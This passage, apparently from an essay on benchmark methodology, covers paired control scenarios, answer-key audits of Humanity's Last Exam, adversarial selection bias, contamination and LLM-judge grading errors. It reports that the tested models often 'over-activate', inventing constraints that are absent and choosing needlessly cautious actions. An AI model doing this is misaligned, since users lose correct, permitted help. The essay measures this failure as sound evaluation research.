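Claude drafted the texts, and people decided the answer key. The team started with 141 candidates and had five trained volunteers judge every version. No volunteer saw two versions of the same scenario in one round. Each volunteer chose the better action or answered "both", "depends" or "neither". A scenario passed only if at least four of the five agreed on the action, no more than one abstained, and their average confidence was at least 3.5 out of 5. Two auditors then compared the Active and Removed versions side by side and had to agree that only the intended fact had changed.

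The team had planned to require an average naturalness rating of at least 4 out of 5, but lowered the minimum to 3 because the original rule would have eliminated every scenario that met the other criteria. It based this change on the ratings alone, without looking at any model's answers.

The 100 scenarios came in batches of 54, 28 and 18. Before any model saw a batch, the team recorded a hash of its text, a short code that changes if anyone edits a word. Outsiders can therefore check that nobody reworded or dropped scenarios after seeing the results. The team also registered its main analysis in advance.

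In July 2026, ten models answered every version seven times. Each reply had to begin with A or B, and the team varied which option came first. A simple program read the letter, which avoided the need for LLM judges, since they grade control versions badly if their instructions mention the constraint.

| Model | *p*_A | *p*_R | Selectivity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 | 0.938 |
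| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 | 0.921 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 | 0.913 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 | 0.908 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.795 | 0.897 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.714 | 0.857 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.653 | 0.826 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.637 | 0.819 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 | 0.805 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 | 0.705 |
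| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 | 0.933 |

All ten models invented constraints more often than they missed them, so plain accuracy overstated every model's performance, by 4.3 points (DeepSeek R1) to 11.1 points (GPT-5.4). Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first on plain accuracy because it never missed a constraint, but fourth on balanced accuracy. DeepSeek R1 rises from fifth to second, and GPT-5.4 drops from seventh to ninth.

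The gaps are better established than the new ranking. Each gap remained statistically significant after correcting for testing ten models at once. But the 95% ranges for selectivity overlap, at 0.74 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.78 to 0.90 for DeepSeek R1, so testing another hundred scenarios might well reverse their order.

Sorting the pairs by a model's most common answer to each version shows differences that a single score doesn't. Claude Opus 4.6 got both versions right in 81 pairs and chose the cautious action for both versions in the other 19. GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5.4 have similar selectivity, but GPT-OSS-120B missed the constraint in more pairs (14 against eight), while GPT-5.4 made the opposite mistake in more pairs (29 against 19).

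The models were generally cautious, except on questions like the car-wash one, where an object has to be at the destination. Across the ten models, under-activation was 27% on these presence questions and at most 8% for each of the other four kinds of constraint. With the constraint in place, GPT-5.4 got 47% of the presence questions right and 100% of the others. Over-activation was between 19% and 28% for all five kinds.

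The two added clauses avoid the flaw in HOB's explicit prompts, which had also changed the question. Adding a remark about the couch's fabric changed accuracy by at most 2.3 points in any model. Accuracy was higher with the constraint stated than with the fabric remark, by 16.1 points for Llama 4 Scout, 12.4 for GPT-OSS-120B and 6.6 for GPT-5.4. These models could often use the constraint when the prompt stated it.

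Only DeepSeek V4 Pro scored above the human score of 0.867, and the difference was too small to matter. The human score is also inflated, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, because the same ratings were used to select the scenarios. If at least four of five raters have to agree on both versions, human selectivity can't be below 0.6, however people in general would answer. A new group of raters would give a fairer comparison.

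In most of these scenarios, over-activation seems to do less harm than the opposite error. Someone who drives to buy a gift card still gets the card, whereas someone who walks to wash the car has wasted the trip. The contract case is an exception, because a buyer that wrongly believes its notice was late may pay for another year of supplies it doesn't need. Balanced accuracy counts both errors equally, so a tester should report both error rates and let readers decide how much weight to give each.

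### Whether a better prompt helps

The first version of the same paper included HOB but not CORE-100, and it reported a simple remedy. Li and colleagues told three models to list the conditions necessary for the goal before answering. They ran all 500 HOB prompts ten times and counted a prompt as correct only if all ten answers were right. GPT-5.4 rose from 65.8% to 74.8% and Llama 4 Scout from 51.2% to 57.8%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell by 0.6 points. An appendix to that version nearly swaps the two gains, giving 9.0 points for Llama and 6.3 for GPT-5.4, so the exact sizes are in doubt. The average gain across the three models was 5.0 points, compared with 3.1 from asking them to think step by step.

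For the revision, the team tried three instructions on four models with CORE-100 and registered all 12 comparisons beforehand. The table shows the change in selectivity:

| Model | Think step by step | List the necessary conditions | Break the goal into steps or resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.013 | +0.027 | +0.010 |
| DeepSeek R1 | +0.004 | −0.010 | +0.041 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.001 | −0.044 | −0.014 |
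| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.009 | −0.019 | −0.056 |

Only one of the 12 comparisons showed a reliable improvement, DeepSeek R1's gain of 0.041 in the last column. With that many comparisons, one is quite likely to look significant by luck, so the best result needed a p-value below 0.05/12, or about 0.0042, and it had one of 0.0032. The same instruction seems to have made GPT-OSS-120B worse, though that result didn't meet the corrected threshold.

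The two versions use "goal decomposition" for different instructions. In the first version, it meant listing the necessary conditions. The revision calls that instruction "precondition listing" and uses "goal decomposition" for the instruction in the last column. So DeepSeek R1's success doesn't replicate the earlier finding. Precondition listing, which had given GPT-5.4 its nine points, lowered that model's selectivity on CORE-100.

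Li and colleagues conclude that apparent fixes "largely vanish under paired scoring". For GPT-5.4, I would put less weight on the pairing than they do.

When the constraint was present, telling GPT-5.4 to list the conditions raised its accuracy on CORE-100 by only 0.4 points, so a test of the same scenarios without controls would also have found almost no benefit. The test that found the earlier gain used different prompts, free-form answers, an LLM judge and the ten-out-of-ten rule, and any of these could explain the difference. DeepSeek R1 is a better example of what pairing adds. The same instruction raised its accuracy by 2.6 points when the constraint was present, but over-activation rose by 3.6 points and cancelled the gain.

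The most striking result came from a fourth instruction, outside the 12 registered comparisons. Models had to imagine that the most prominent place or resource in the prompt was unavailable, and check whether their answer would still work. With the constraint present, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell by only 0.3 points, so the instruction would have looked harmless without the control versions, which showed that over-activation rose by 30.8 points.

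These results cover one wording of each instruction on four models, so another prompt might still help.

The revision changed a second finding. In the first version, weakening the misleading cue had no consistent effect, with scores of 62.8% for strong cues, 56.2% for medium and 59.6% for weak. In the revision, which counts individual tries, scores improved steadily as the cues got weaker. Anyone citing the paper needs to say which version they mean.

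### MedEinst

*MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes an unaltered version of each case, which Kim and colleagues' medical questions lacked. The dataset has 5,383 pairs covering 49 diseases.

In one pair, a 22-year-old smoker has sudden stabbing chest pain, shortness of breath, a fast pulse and low oxygen, and a relative once had a collapsed lung. In the control case, the patient has had one too, and the diagnosis in the answer key is another collapsed lung. The altered case, which Chen and colleagues call the trap, changes only the patient's own history, replacing the collapsed lung with a blood clot in a deep vein. The diagnosis in the answer key then becomes pulmonary embolism, a clot that has reached the lung.

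The team made the pairs from DDXPlus, a large dataset of computer-generated patients. Out of 226,814 records, it kept those in which the correct disease and its closest rival differed in probability by less than 0.5%. A language model turned each record into a patient's own account. The model then replaced the details that pointed to the correct disease with details typical of the rival, taken from the dataset's descriptions of diseases. The team kept a pair if at least two of three models (GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) classified the altered case as pointing to the rival.

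Four physicians, each with more than eight years of experience, reviewed 1,500 of the pairs by answering seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the case was plausible and the edit minimal. They passed 96.1% of the pairs, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.79, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The overall pass rate is inconsistent with the 94.3% pass rate on the hardest question if both count the same thing, because a pair had to pass all seven questions. Even so, a failure rate near 4% would leave only about 150 faulty pairs among those the physicians didn't review, too few to change the main results.

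The main score, the Bias Trap Rate, covers only the pairs whose control case the model got right:

Bias Trap Rate = *N*(control right, and the control's diagnosis repeated on the trap) / *N*(control right).

The first and last columns below are shares of all pairs. The middle three break down the pairs whose control version the model answered correctly, and the second and third of these are calculated from the published rates.

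| Model | Control right | Repeated the old diagnosis (Bias Trap Rate) | Gave the new diagnosis | Gave a third disease | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.3% | 51.9% | 29.1% | 19.1% | 15.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 60.9% | 20.5% | 18.6% | 11.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 47.8% | 47.1% | 26.1% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.2% | 46.1% | 26.8% | 27.1% | 11.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1% | 43.0% | 29.4% | 27.7% | 12.4% |

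Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 found the new diagnosis equally often, but Claude's Bias Trap Rate is nine points lower because more of its wrong answers named a third disease. A lower Bias Trap Rate can therefore reflect different errors rather than better use of the evidence.

Chen and colleagues argue that stronger models are more easily trapped because they have learned the usual patterns too well. Their results offer little support for this. GPT-5 got both cases in a pair right more often than any other model tested without an added agent system. Baichuan-M2-32B, a medical model that got only 45% of the control cases right, had the highest Bias Trap Rate, at 66.1%.

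A bigger problem is that the team chose records whose control cases leave the correct disease and its rival almost tied, so neither is an obvious answer. A program that picked between the two at random would get half the controls right and have a Bias Trap Rate of 50%, close to GPT-5's results. GPT-5 wasn't necessarily guessing, but we can't conclude from the scores that a strong first impression misled it. A control case with one clearly favoured diagnosis would test that much better.

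The fact meant to decide the answer also doesn't always settle it. The amendment settles the contract case, but a past clot only makes an embolism more likely. A young smoker with sudden chest pain and a family history of collapsed lungs could still have a collapsed lung, so a doctor would order a scan before choosing between the two diagnoses.

Three of the tested models, GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also helped to choose the questions. Dropping the pairs they rejected probably removed some on which they would have disagreed with the answer key, which gives them an advantage over the other models, though its size is hard to estimate. Judging was also easier than taking the test, because a judge sees the proposed diagnosis and only has to find it convincing. That may be why GPT-5 and Gemini did so poorly on cases that a panel including both had approved. The physicians' review shows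 that the pairs are plausible, but not how often a physician would reach the intended diagnosis unaided. For CORE-100, the raters had to choose an answer themselves.

### What else an edit changes

Changing a fact in a question also changes its wording, and models sometimes change their answers because of the wording alone. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical examination questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they only paraphrased a sentence, it changed its answer 14.1% of the time, so the 14.9% is little evidence that the model is sensitive to gender.

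They recommend comparing every edit with a rewording that keeps the meaning and changes about as many words. When they applied this to an earlier study of medical decisions, only 5 of 120 tests still showed an effect beyond general sensitivity to wording. They still found a clear gender bias in a task of guessing people's occupations from short biographies.

For the contract pair, a third version could describe the amendment as "extending" the notice period instead of "raising" it. The right answer is still "late". If a model switches to "in time" as often after this rewording as after the change from supply to storage, its switching doesn't show whether it understood the amendment.

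CORE-100's remark about the couch's fabric is a partial check of this kind. The remark changed accuracy by at most 2.3 points, while removing the constraint changed the models' choices by 41 to 88 points, so wording can't explain much of their selectivity. MedEinst has no equivalent. Because its two diagnoses start out almost tied, a model that changes its answer for no good reason could easily pick the right one, so some of the correct answers to the altered cases may be luck.

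### Cost, artificial edits and forced choice

Good pairs take a lot of work. Producing the 100 usable scenarios in CORE-100 took 3,620 ratings, including those from repeat rounds, in addition to the auditors' work. Running four versions of each scenario seven times on ten models then took 28,000 replies. Even with that many replies, the 95% range for a model's selectivity extends 0.05 to 0.10 on either side of the estimate, so separating two similar models would take several times as many pairs.

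The edited version also tends to read less naturally. Over three rounds, raters scored the naturalness of CORE-100's Active texts between 3.96 and 4.18 out of 5, but the Removed texts only between 3.29 and 3.56. The contract control has the same weakness, because people asking about a supply contract don't usually mention an amendment to a storage contract, so a model may reasonably treat it as relevant. Putting both contracts and the amendment in a file helps, because files normally contain papers unrelated to the question.

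A forced choice makes pairs easy to score but rules out useful replies, such as a request to see the amendment. However, models can overuse a third option. On Chang's hardest cases, about what would have happened if something had been different, models could answer that it depended on missing information. GPT-5.2 did so 92% of the time and correctly rejected only 20% of the invalid claims, compared with 75% for the much older GPT-4 Turbo. A test with only two options would not have revealed this hedging. If the contract pair allows "it depends", the answer key should mark it wrong on both versions, since each states which contract the amendment changes. A third version could say only that the companies signed "an amendment raising the notice period to 90 days", without naming the contract. A reply asking which contract was amended should get full marks on that version.

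## Checking the answer key and choosing which questions to keep

The person who wrote a question is poorly suited to check its answer key, because they already know which answer they intended. A different person should first answer the question without seeing the key, then read the key and argue against it.

In the version of the contract case where the seller's account manager e-mails, "Don't worry, it's still sixty days," the notice was late according to the key. A lawyer may object that the notice was in time because the seller waived the 90-day term, meaning that it gave up its right to insist on it. The writer can only partly answer this objection using the dates. The e-mail is dated 14 October, after the 2 October deadline, so it can't have caused the buyer to miss the deadline. (If it were dated 25 September, the lawyer would have a much stronger case.) But a company can also waive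 a deadline that has already passed.

The writer could add a clause that lets only a director waive a term, and only in a signed document. Some courts let a company's conduct override such a clause, so a small chance of waiver would remain. Alternatively, the e-mail could come from the buyer's own office manager, who can't waive the seller's rights. That rules out waiver by e-mail but makes the e-mail less tempting, because the reassurance no longer comes from the other side. If the lawyer can still defend "in time" after these changes, the writer should drop the item.

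In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam in two stages. Outside experts first judged each question, its answer and its worked solution, and several models attempted it eight times each. A second group of experts then weighed the first group's judgements and the models' attempts. For questions that looked fixable, two teams separately proposed repairs that kept the question's original purpose, and a final reviewer chose between them or combined them. Questions that nobody could settle went into a separate group, labelled with the expertise needed to resolve them.

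One correction concerned speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each piece. The question was how often the larger model accepts the draft if the two models are identical. The original answer was less than 100% of the time, because drafting and checking use hardware routines that round numbers slightly differently. The corrected answer is 100%, because the acceptance rule depends only on the ratio of the two models' probabilities, which is 1. This is true of the method, but the original answer may be true of a real machine, so the question writer needs to specify which case is meant.

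A program can use results from many models to flag questions whose answer key may be wrong. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates how the chance of answering each question correctly rises with ability. If strong models do worse on a question than weak ones, the key may be wrong. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes three recurring sources of wrong labels. The most common was an automatic rule that marked a reply as correct because it fit the benchmark's format, not because it was the better answer. The others were errors carried over from older datasets and questions with no stable best answer. On a judgement test, a person still has to reread the flagged questions, because a sound question with a tempting wrong answer can produce the same pattern. On TruthfulQA, for example, the largest models were generally the least truthful,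 and this wasn't due to faulty keys.

### Whether the car-wash question is fair

IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* quotes a critic who called the car-wash question a "stupid and unclear example". Others said a good assistant would ask why the user was going to the car wash. Chris Hay, an IBM scientist, replied that this "would get annoying really quickly".

Another common objection was that people would fail too. In Wunderlich's poll of 10,000 people, which the company Rapidata ran, 71.5% chose to drive, a better result than 46 of the 53 models achieved over ten runs each. (Wunderlich's article says 48, but by its own figures seven models scored higher than the people.)

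The poll supports the key without ending the dispute. Most people understood the question as intended, but 28.5% is a large minority, and nobody asked them for their reasons. Some may have pictured the car already at the car wash, and others may have tapped a button too quickly. If CORE-100's raters had been like these people, the chance that at least four out of five would choose to drive, as its rule requires, would have been

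0.715⁵ + 5 × 0.715⁴ × 0.285 ≈ 0.56.

A vote among raters isn't enough to settle the correct answer. Many people say the ball in the bat-and-ball problem costs ten cents, but they can see their mistake once someone shows them the arithmetic. A tester can check a disputed item the same way, by showing the intended reasoning to the raters who disagreed. If they accept it, the item is hard but sound. If they still have a reasonable objection, the item needs rewording.

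The models' explanations are a better reply to the charge of ambiguity. According to Wunderlich, the models that chose walking all argued that 50 metres is a short distance and that walking saves fuel. If a model had assumed the car was already there, we would expect its explanation to mention that. These explanations may not show what caused the choice, but they offer little support for the charitable reading that the models made this assumption.

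### How many people make a baseline

A human baseline is the score of people who answered the same items as the models. Rapidata's poll has a standard error of less than half a percentage point, but it covers only one question. SimpleBench's human score of 83.7% comes from many questions but only nine people.

The range of 79% to 89% given earlier for that score treats all 225 answers as independent. But some people are better at such questions than others, so the score also depends on which nine took part. Suppose that people's true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. The variance of the average is then

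0.10² / 9 + (0.837 × 0.163 − 0.10²) / 225 ≈ 0.0017,

which gives a standard error of about 4 points and a range of roughly 76% to 92%. Asking the same nine people more questions would shrink only the second term, which is already the smaller one. To narrow the range much further, the tester needs more people.

A fair human baseline also gives people enough time and a reason to try, because people tapping one of two buttons are a poor comparison for a model that reasons for a minute.

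### Keeping the questions that a model gets wrong

A tester may learn little even from sound items if every model passes nearly all of them. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, estimate that a few thousand examples are enough to detect an improvement in accuracy from 80% to 81%. Detecting an improvement from 98% to 98.1%, which removes the same share of errors, takes about a hundred times as many.

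Adversarial selection avoids this problem by keeping only the items that a chosen model got wrong. Wu and colleagues kept trap questions that a strong reasoning model got wrong, and Kelly and colleagues built Humanity's First Exam from questions that at least one model had already answered incorrectly.

The method also collects mistakes in the key. Suppose that a writer has 1,000 items and 5% of the keys are wrong. A model answers 90% of the 950 sound items correctly, so it fails 95 of them. On the 50 items with wrong keys, it "fails" 95% of the time, usually because it gave the right answer, which adds 47.5. If the writer keeps only the failures, the share with wrong keys is

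47.5 / (95 + 47.5) = 1/3.

The share grows as the model improves, because it makes fewer real errors while the wrong keys stay wrong:

| Model's accuracy on sound items | Items kept | Share with wrong keys |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 523 | 9% |
| 90% | 143 | 33% |
| 98% | 67 | 71% |

The writer should therefore check the keys again after selection, which also takes less work because fewer items remain. In the middle row, a reviewer who catches 80% of the wrong keys and discards no sound items reduces the share of wrong keys from 33% to 9%.

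Luck is another source of error. Suppose that a model has a 90% chance of answering each of 1,000 sound items correctly, and the writer tries each item four times. The chance of at least one failure is

1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.344,

so about 344 items would look like weaknesses, although none is harder for the model than the rest. On a fresh run, it would get about 90% of them right.

Requiring four failures out of four would remove nearly all of these items, since bad luck produces that result only once in 10,000 times. But a model also tends to fail every time on an item with a wrong key, so the stricter rule makes checking the keys even more important.

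Testers should also publish scores from new runs, not from the runs they used to select questions. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) uses a similar separation to study leaderboards, where the top model's rank is partly due to luck. It ranks models on a random half of the tasks, scores them on the other half, and repeats this 200 times for each benchmark.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a widely used test built by such filtering. According to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, a short-answer question passed only if every filter model got it wrong, while a multiple-choice question passed if at most one got it right, to allow for a lucky guess. The filter models were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, with two more for questions without images. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. Experts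 helped refine these and narrowed them to 6,000, from which the organisers chose the 2,500 public questions and a private set.

The organisers did not expect the reviewers to verify every worked solution in full, which is risky after such a strict filter. If, for example, 4% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong answer key and all of those passed the filter, they would make up 2,800 of the 13,000 that got through, or about 22%. Careful contributors could therefore still produce a set with many errors.

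FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for science, checked 321 of the exam's biology and chemistry questions with an AI literature-search tool and independent experts. It reported that about 29% of the answers were wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, adds that published research supported about half of the answers and that about 20% depended on interpretation. Ríos attributes the errors to the selection rule.

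The organisers reply that, based on a second audit of 200 questions, they estimate that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public set's answers. They put the figure at about 18% for biology, chemistry and health questions. That rises to 25% if one reviewer's disagreement counts against a question, which they say is close to FutureHouse's method. They also argue that some answers come from contributors' own experiments, so a literature search can't confirm them, and that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option.

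The point about single reviewers is a good one, since several reviews depended on an old paper that only one person knew. The argument from unpublished experiments is weaker. An answer based on them may be right, but if nobody else can check it, a model's failure to match it is poor evidence that the model is wrong. In any case, 18% is far too many to ignore when comparing two models whose scores differ by a few points.

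Zhai and colleagues passed 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Many of the revisions affected only the worked solution, which doesn't count towards a model's score. The table shows accuracy on the text-only questions, and separately on those where the question or answer changed:

| Model | All, original | All, revised | Changed, original | Changed, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
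| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |

GPT-5.2 gained 38.0 points on the changed questions and 10.0 overall, so the changed questions must make up about a quarter of the full set. It also moved from third place to first on the changed questions, which shows that the faults had distorted comparisons between models there. The order of the four models on the full set stayed the same.

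The gains may be somewhat overstated because the reviewers used models' answers as evidence. They were more likely to examine a question if models agreed on an answer that differed from the key, and the corrected key was then more likely to match the models' answer. Some repairs only fixed faulty notation, which would make a question easier to read without showing that its original answer was wrong.

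Wrong keys also limit the score a perfect model can reach. If 15% of the keys are wrong, the limit is about 85%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 49.8% without tools in mid-2026, according to ddxgz in *Frontier Model Benchmarks Need Maintenance, Audits, and Rolling Updates*. The organisers have announced HLE-Rolling, a regularly updated version, partly for when models reach that limit.

### Finding hard legal problems by trial

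Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers, looked for hard cases in a more practical setting. *Introducing BigLaw Bench* (Toulme, 2026) describes its research problems in US case law, which leading models couldn't solve even with web search. In one problem, a company buys a business and promises the seller further payments if the business does well. The buyer then moves key salespeople and changes prices, and the model has to assess whether this breaks the agreement.

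Harvey and its data partner, Snorkel AI, started from tasks that lawyers do, such as writing a research memo or planning a defence. They then tested models on the problems to find the hard ones, instead of predicting which would be hard. Toulme warns that making a benchmark esoteric is an easy way to make it difficult but also "a great way to make a benchmark useless".

They also had to decide what counted as failure. A partly correct answer with good citations can still save a lawyer time, so they looked for the score below which answers stopped being helpful. That score was 60% of the criteria in the rubric, the list a grader uses to mark a reply. This threshold is more useful than failing a reply for one missed detail, but it depends on the rubric. If half of the criteria are points that a competent lawyer would leave out, every good reply will fail and the problem will look hard. A lawyer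 should therefore review the rubrics of the selected problems, just as a reviewer rechecks the keys of selected items.

### Whether selection is fair to the models used for it

Keeping only the questions that one model fails can make that model look worse than another of equal ability. Suppose two models each answer 90% of 1,000 questions correctly and their errors are independent. On the 100 questions that the first model failed, it scores 0% and the second scores about 90%, though they were equally accurate on the full set. Bowman and Dahl object to this method, called adversarial selection, because a model can top the leaderboard by making different errors instead of fewer. They add that the method removes questions testing skills that the selecting model has mastered but another model may lack. In their view, collecting a model's failures is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful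 benchmark.

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured the effect with 18 models and four existing datasets. They filtered the datasets with AFLite, which trains many simple classifiers on a model's internal representation of each example. AFLite discards the examples that most of the classifiers get right, then repeats this on the rest.

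On one test of whether one sentence implies another, most models scored 80% to 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, and random guessing would score about 33%. The ranking also changed with the choice of filter. When the filter used the same underlying model as the one being tested, no models rose in the ranking and they usually fell several places, except for the weakest, which had little room to fall.

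Phang and colleagues acknowledge that some reshuffling of the rankings is inevitable once all the scores are close to chance, but the filtering model's consistent fall is harder to explain by chance. They also found that stronger filters kept more examples on which the human labellers had disagreed. Those examples may be hard, ambiguous or mislabelled, which is the same danger as in the calculation with wrong keys. All of their models were small by today's standards, and they filtered by internal representations rather than simply keeping a chatbot's wrong answers, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

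Phang and colleagues suggested filtering with several different models but didn't test this, and they warned that it wouldn't solve the problem of disputed labels. Humanity's Last Exam filtered its questions with several models. DeepSeek-R1, which wasn't one of the filters, scored 8.5% on the text-only questions, while o1, which was, scored 8.0% on the full set. This rough comparison shows no clear penalty for o1 from being used as a filter, but we can't rule one out without both models' scores on the unfiltered questions.

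*JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, includes a more direct check for selection bias. Its filter kept harmful questions that at least two of five model families refused to answer, so any bias should raise those families' safety scores. The check compares 15 models from these families with three from other families on 2,345 questions. Three models are a small comparison group, and they may be more or less safe for other reasons. A stronger check would use model A to select one set of questions and model B to select another from the same drafts, then test both models on both sets. If each model does worse on the set it selected, selection is the likely cause.

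### Clues in the answer options

A set can also be too easy because the options reveal the answer. The basic check is to show a model the options without the question.

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) refines this check, because a model that sees only the options may legitimately infer the question. If the options are a foam plate, motor oil, medicine and a soda can, the model may guess that the question is about recycling and choose the can. But it may also choose the can just because it is the only drink. *BenchMarker* therefore has three models answer from the options and guess the question. It reports a shortcut only if the models' majority answer is right and the guessed question doesn't match the real one. By this measure, 21% of the questions in SocialIQA, a test of everyday social understanding, had shortcuts.

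Namjoo and colleagues propose a program that repeatedly drops the pair of answers whose wording most strongly reinforces the overall difference between true and false answers, then restores any pair it can without exceeding a set limit. On TruthfulQA, this left 476 of 790 pairs. They measure how much the wording gives away by the chance that a simple classifier ranks a random true answer above a random false one, where 50% means the wording gives no clue. The filtering lowered this chance from 71.5% to 52.8%. In HaluEval, a set of true and invented answers, it was 97.3%, largely because the invented answers averaged 11.2 words and the true ones 2.3.

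Rewriting the options can introduce faults. Balepur and colleagues found that MMLU-Pro, a harder version of a popular knowledge test, used a language model to write additional options that were meant to be wrong. This lowered scores, but some of the new options were implausible and others were correct. A tester who looks only at the scores could mistake the extra correct options for an improvement, because models that choose them are marked wrong.

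### Questions that models have seen before

Contamination means that a test item, often with its answer, was in a model's training data. Balepur and colleagues searched the web for exact or near-exact copies of test questions and found copies of 47% of the questions in TruthfulQA. Models tended to score higher on the questions that were online. The search misses many copies that people can find, so the share online may be higher. However, a copy online doesn't prove that a particular model trained on it.

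Marina Danilevsky, another IBM scientist, says that the car-wash example no longer works because models have learned it from Reddit. But a model can learn one famous example and still fail on similar ones. In July 2026, GPT-5.4 missed the constraint in about half of CORE-100's presence questions.

The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam keep some questions private so that they can compare a model's scores on the public and private questions. A much higher score on the public questions would suggest contamination. As of March 2026, however, Scale AI, which helped to create the exam, didn't publish scores on the private questions, so outsiders couldn't make the comparison.

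For the contract case, the writer can keep some items unpublished and make new versions of the others. Changing the notice periods to 45 and 75 days, and the dates to match, preserves the problem but makes a memorised answer less useful. If models do worse on the new versions than on the published one, they have probably memorised some of the published material.

### How often the failure happens in ordinary use

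A model's failure rate on a selected set doesn't measure how often it fails its users. The writer in the first calculation kept only the items that the model failed, so the model's failure rate on that set is 100%, compared with 10% on the sound drafts. If one in 50 real questions about contracts involves an amendment that changes the answer, and the model fails 10% of those and gets the rest right, its failure rate in ordinary use is 0.02 × 0.10, or 0.2%.

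All three figures describe the same model. Even the last one is uncertain, because writers design their drafts to mislead, and real contract questions may be easier or messier. To measure the rate directly, a tester needs a random sample of real requests and someone to check the replies. At a failure rate of 0.2%, a tester needs about 1,500 requests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Testers find failures much faster with a selected set, and if the writer also reports how many drafts they tried and kept, readers can at least see how hard the failures were to find.

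## Grading the answers and repeating the trials

A sound question with a correct key can still produce a misleading score if the grader rewards the wrong things. Here are two replies to the buyer in the contract case, whose file contains the signed amendment:

> Yes. Clause 14.2 requires 60 days' notice before 31 December, and you gave notice on 20 October, 72 days ahead. I suggest keeping your proof of delivery and asking the seller to confirm the end date.

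> No. The March amendment requires 90 days, so your notice was late.

Some grading methods would give the long reply a higher score, although only the short reply is right. The long reply cites a real clause, counts correctly and gives practical advice, while the short reply gives nothing beyond the correct answer.

### Forced choice and LLM judges

Li and colleagues used a forced-choice format for CORE-100, and a program read the letter at the start of each reply. At least 99.3% of replies followed the format, and the team excluded the rest.

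Good writing can't affect the score when a program checks only which option the model chose. But a model that correctly calls a notice late gets full marks even if it reached that answer by miscounting the days. The program also can't grade work that has no fixed options, such as a letter of advice.

Free text can be graded by an LLM judge, a language model that compares each reply with the answer key. Li and colleagues used Qwen3-32B to judge replies to HOB, their larger set of prompts, and had two people regrade 300 of the replies. The people agreed with the judge 89.7% of the time. Agreement was 75% to 87% on prompts with the constraint removed and 89% to 97% on the others.

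To find out why, the team had GPT-5.4 grade 480 CORE-100 replies for which the program had already given the correct marks. In one condition, the judge's instructions included notes on what the scenario tested, such as "drive-through requires a vehicle". The notes described the version with the constraint, but the judge received them for every version. Its marks matched the program's on all 360 replies to versions where the constraint applied, but on only 25 of the 120 replies to control versions. Of the 96 correct control replies, the judge marked 95 wrong.

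The judge therefore marked 119 of the 120 control replies as wrong. A tester who trusted it would have estimated accuracy on the controls at about 1% instead of 80%, and concluded that the models apply constraints everywhere.

In the other condition, the judge saw only the question, the correct answer and the reply, and it agreed with the program on all 480. The task was easy because each reply began with the chosen letter. The result therefore doesn't show that neutral instructions work as well on free text. Each version of the contract pair still needs its own key. If the judge reads in its notes that the amendment raises the notice period to 90 days, it may mark a correct answer of "in time" as wrong on the control version, where the amendment changes the storage contract.

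### Weighting the decisive fact in a rubric

This rubric for the contract case gives a point for each criterion:

| Criterion | Long reply | Short reply |
|---|---|---|
| Cites clause 14.2 | 1 | 0 |
| Gives the date of the notice | 1 | 0 |
| Counts 72 days | 1 | 0 |
| Recommends a next step | 1 | 0 |
| Applies the 90 days from the amendment | 0 | 1 |
| Concludes that the notice was late | 0 | 1 |
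| Total | 4 | 2 |

The wrong reply scores two points more than the short one. To prevent this, the last two criteria together must be worth more than the other four. If those two are worth three points each, the short reply scores six and the wrong reply scores four.

That still gives the long reply 40% of the ten available points for advice that could cost the buyer another year of supplies. A stricter rule makes the decisive fact a condition for any credit:

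score = *D* × (½ + ½*q*),

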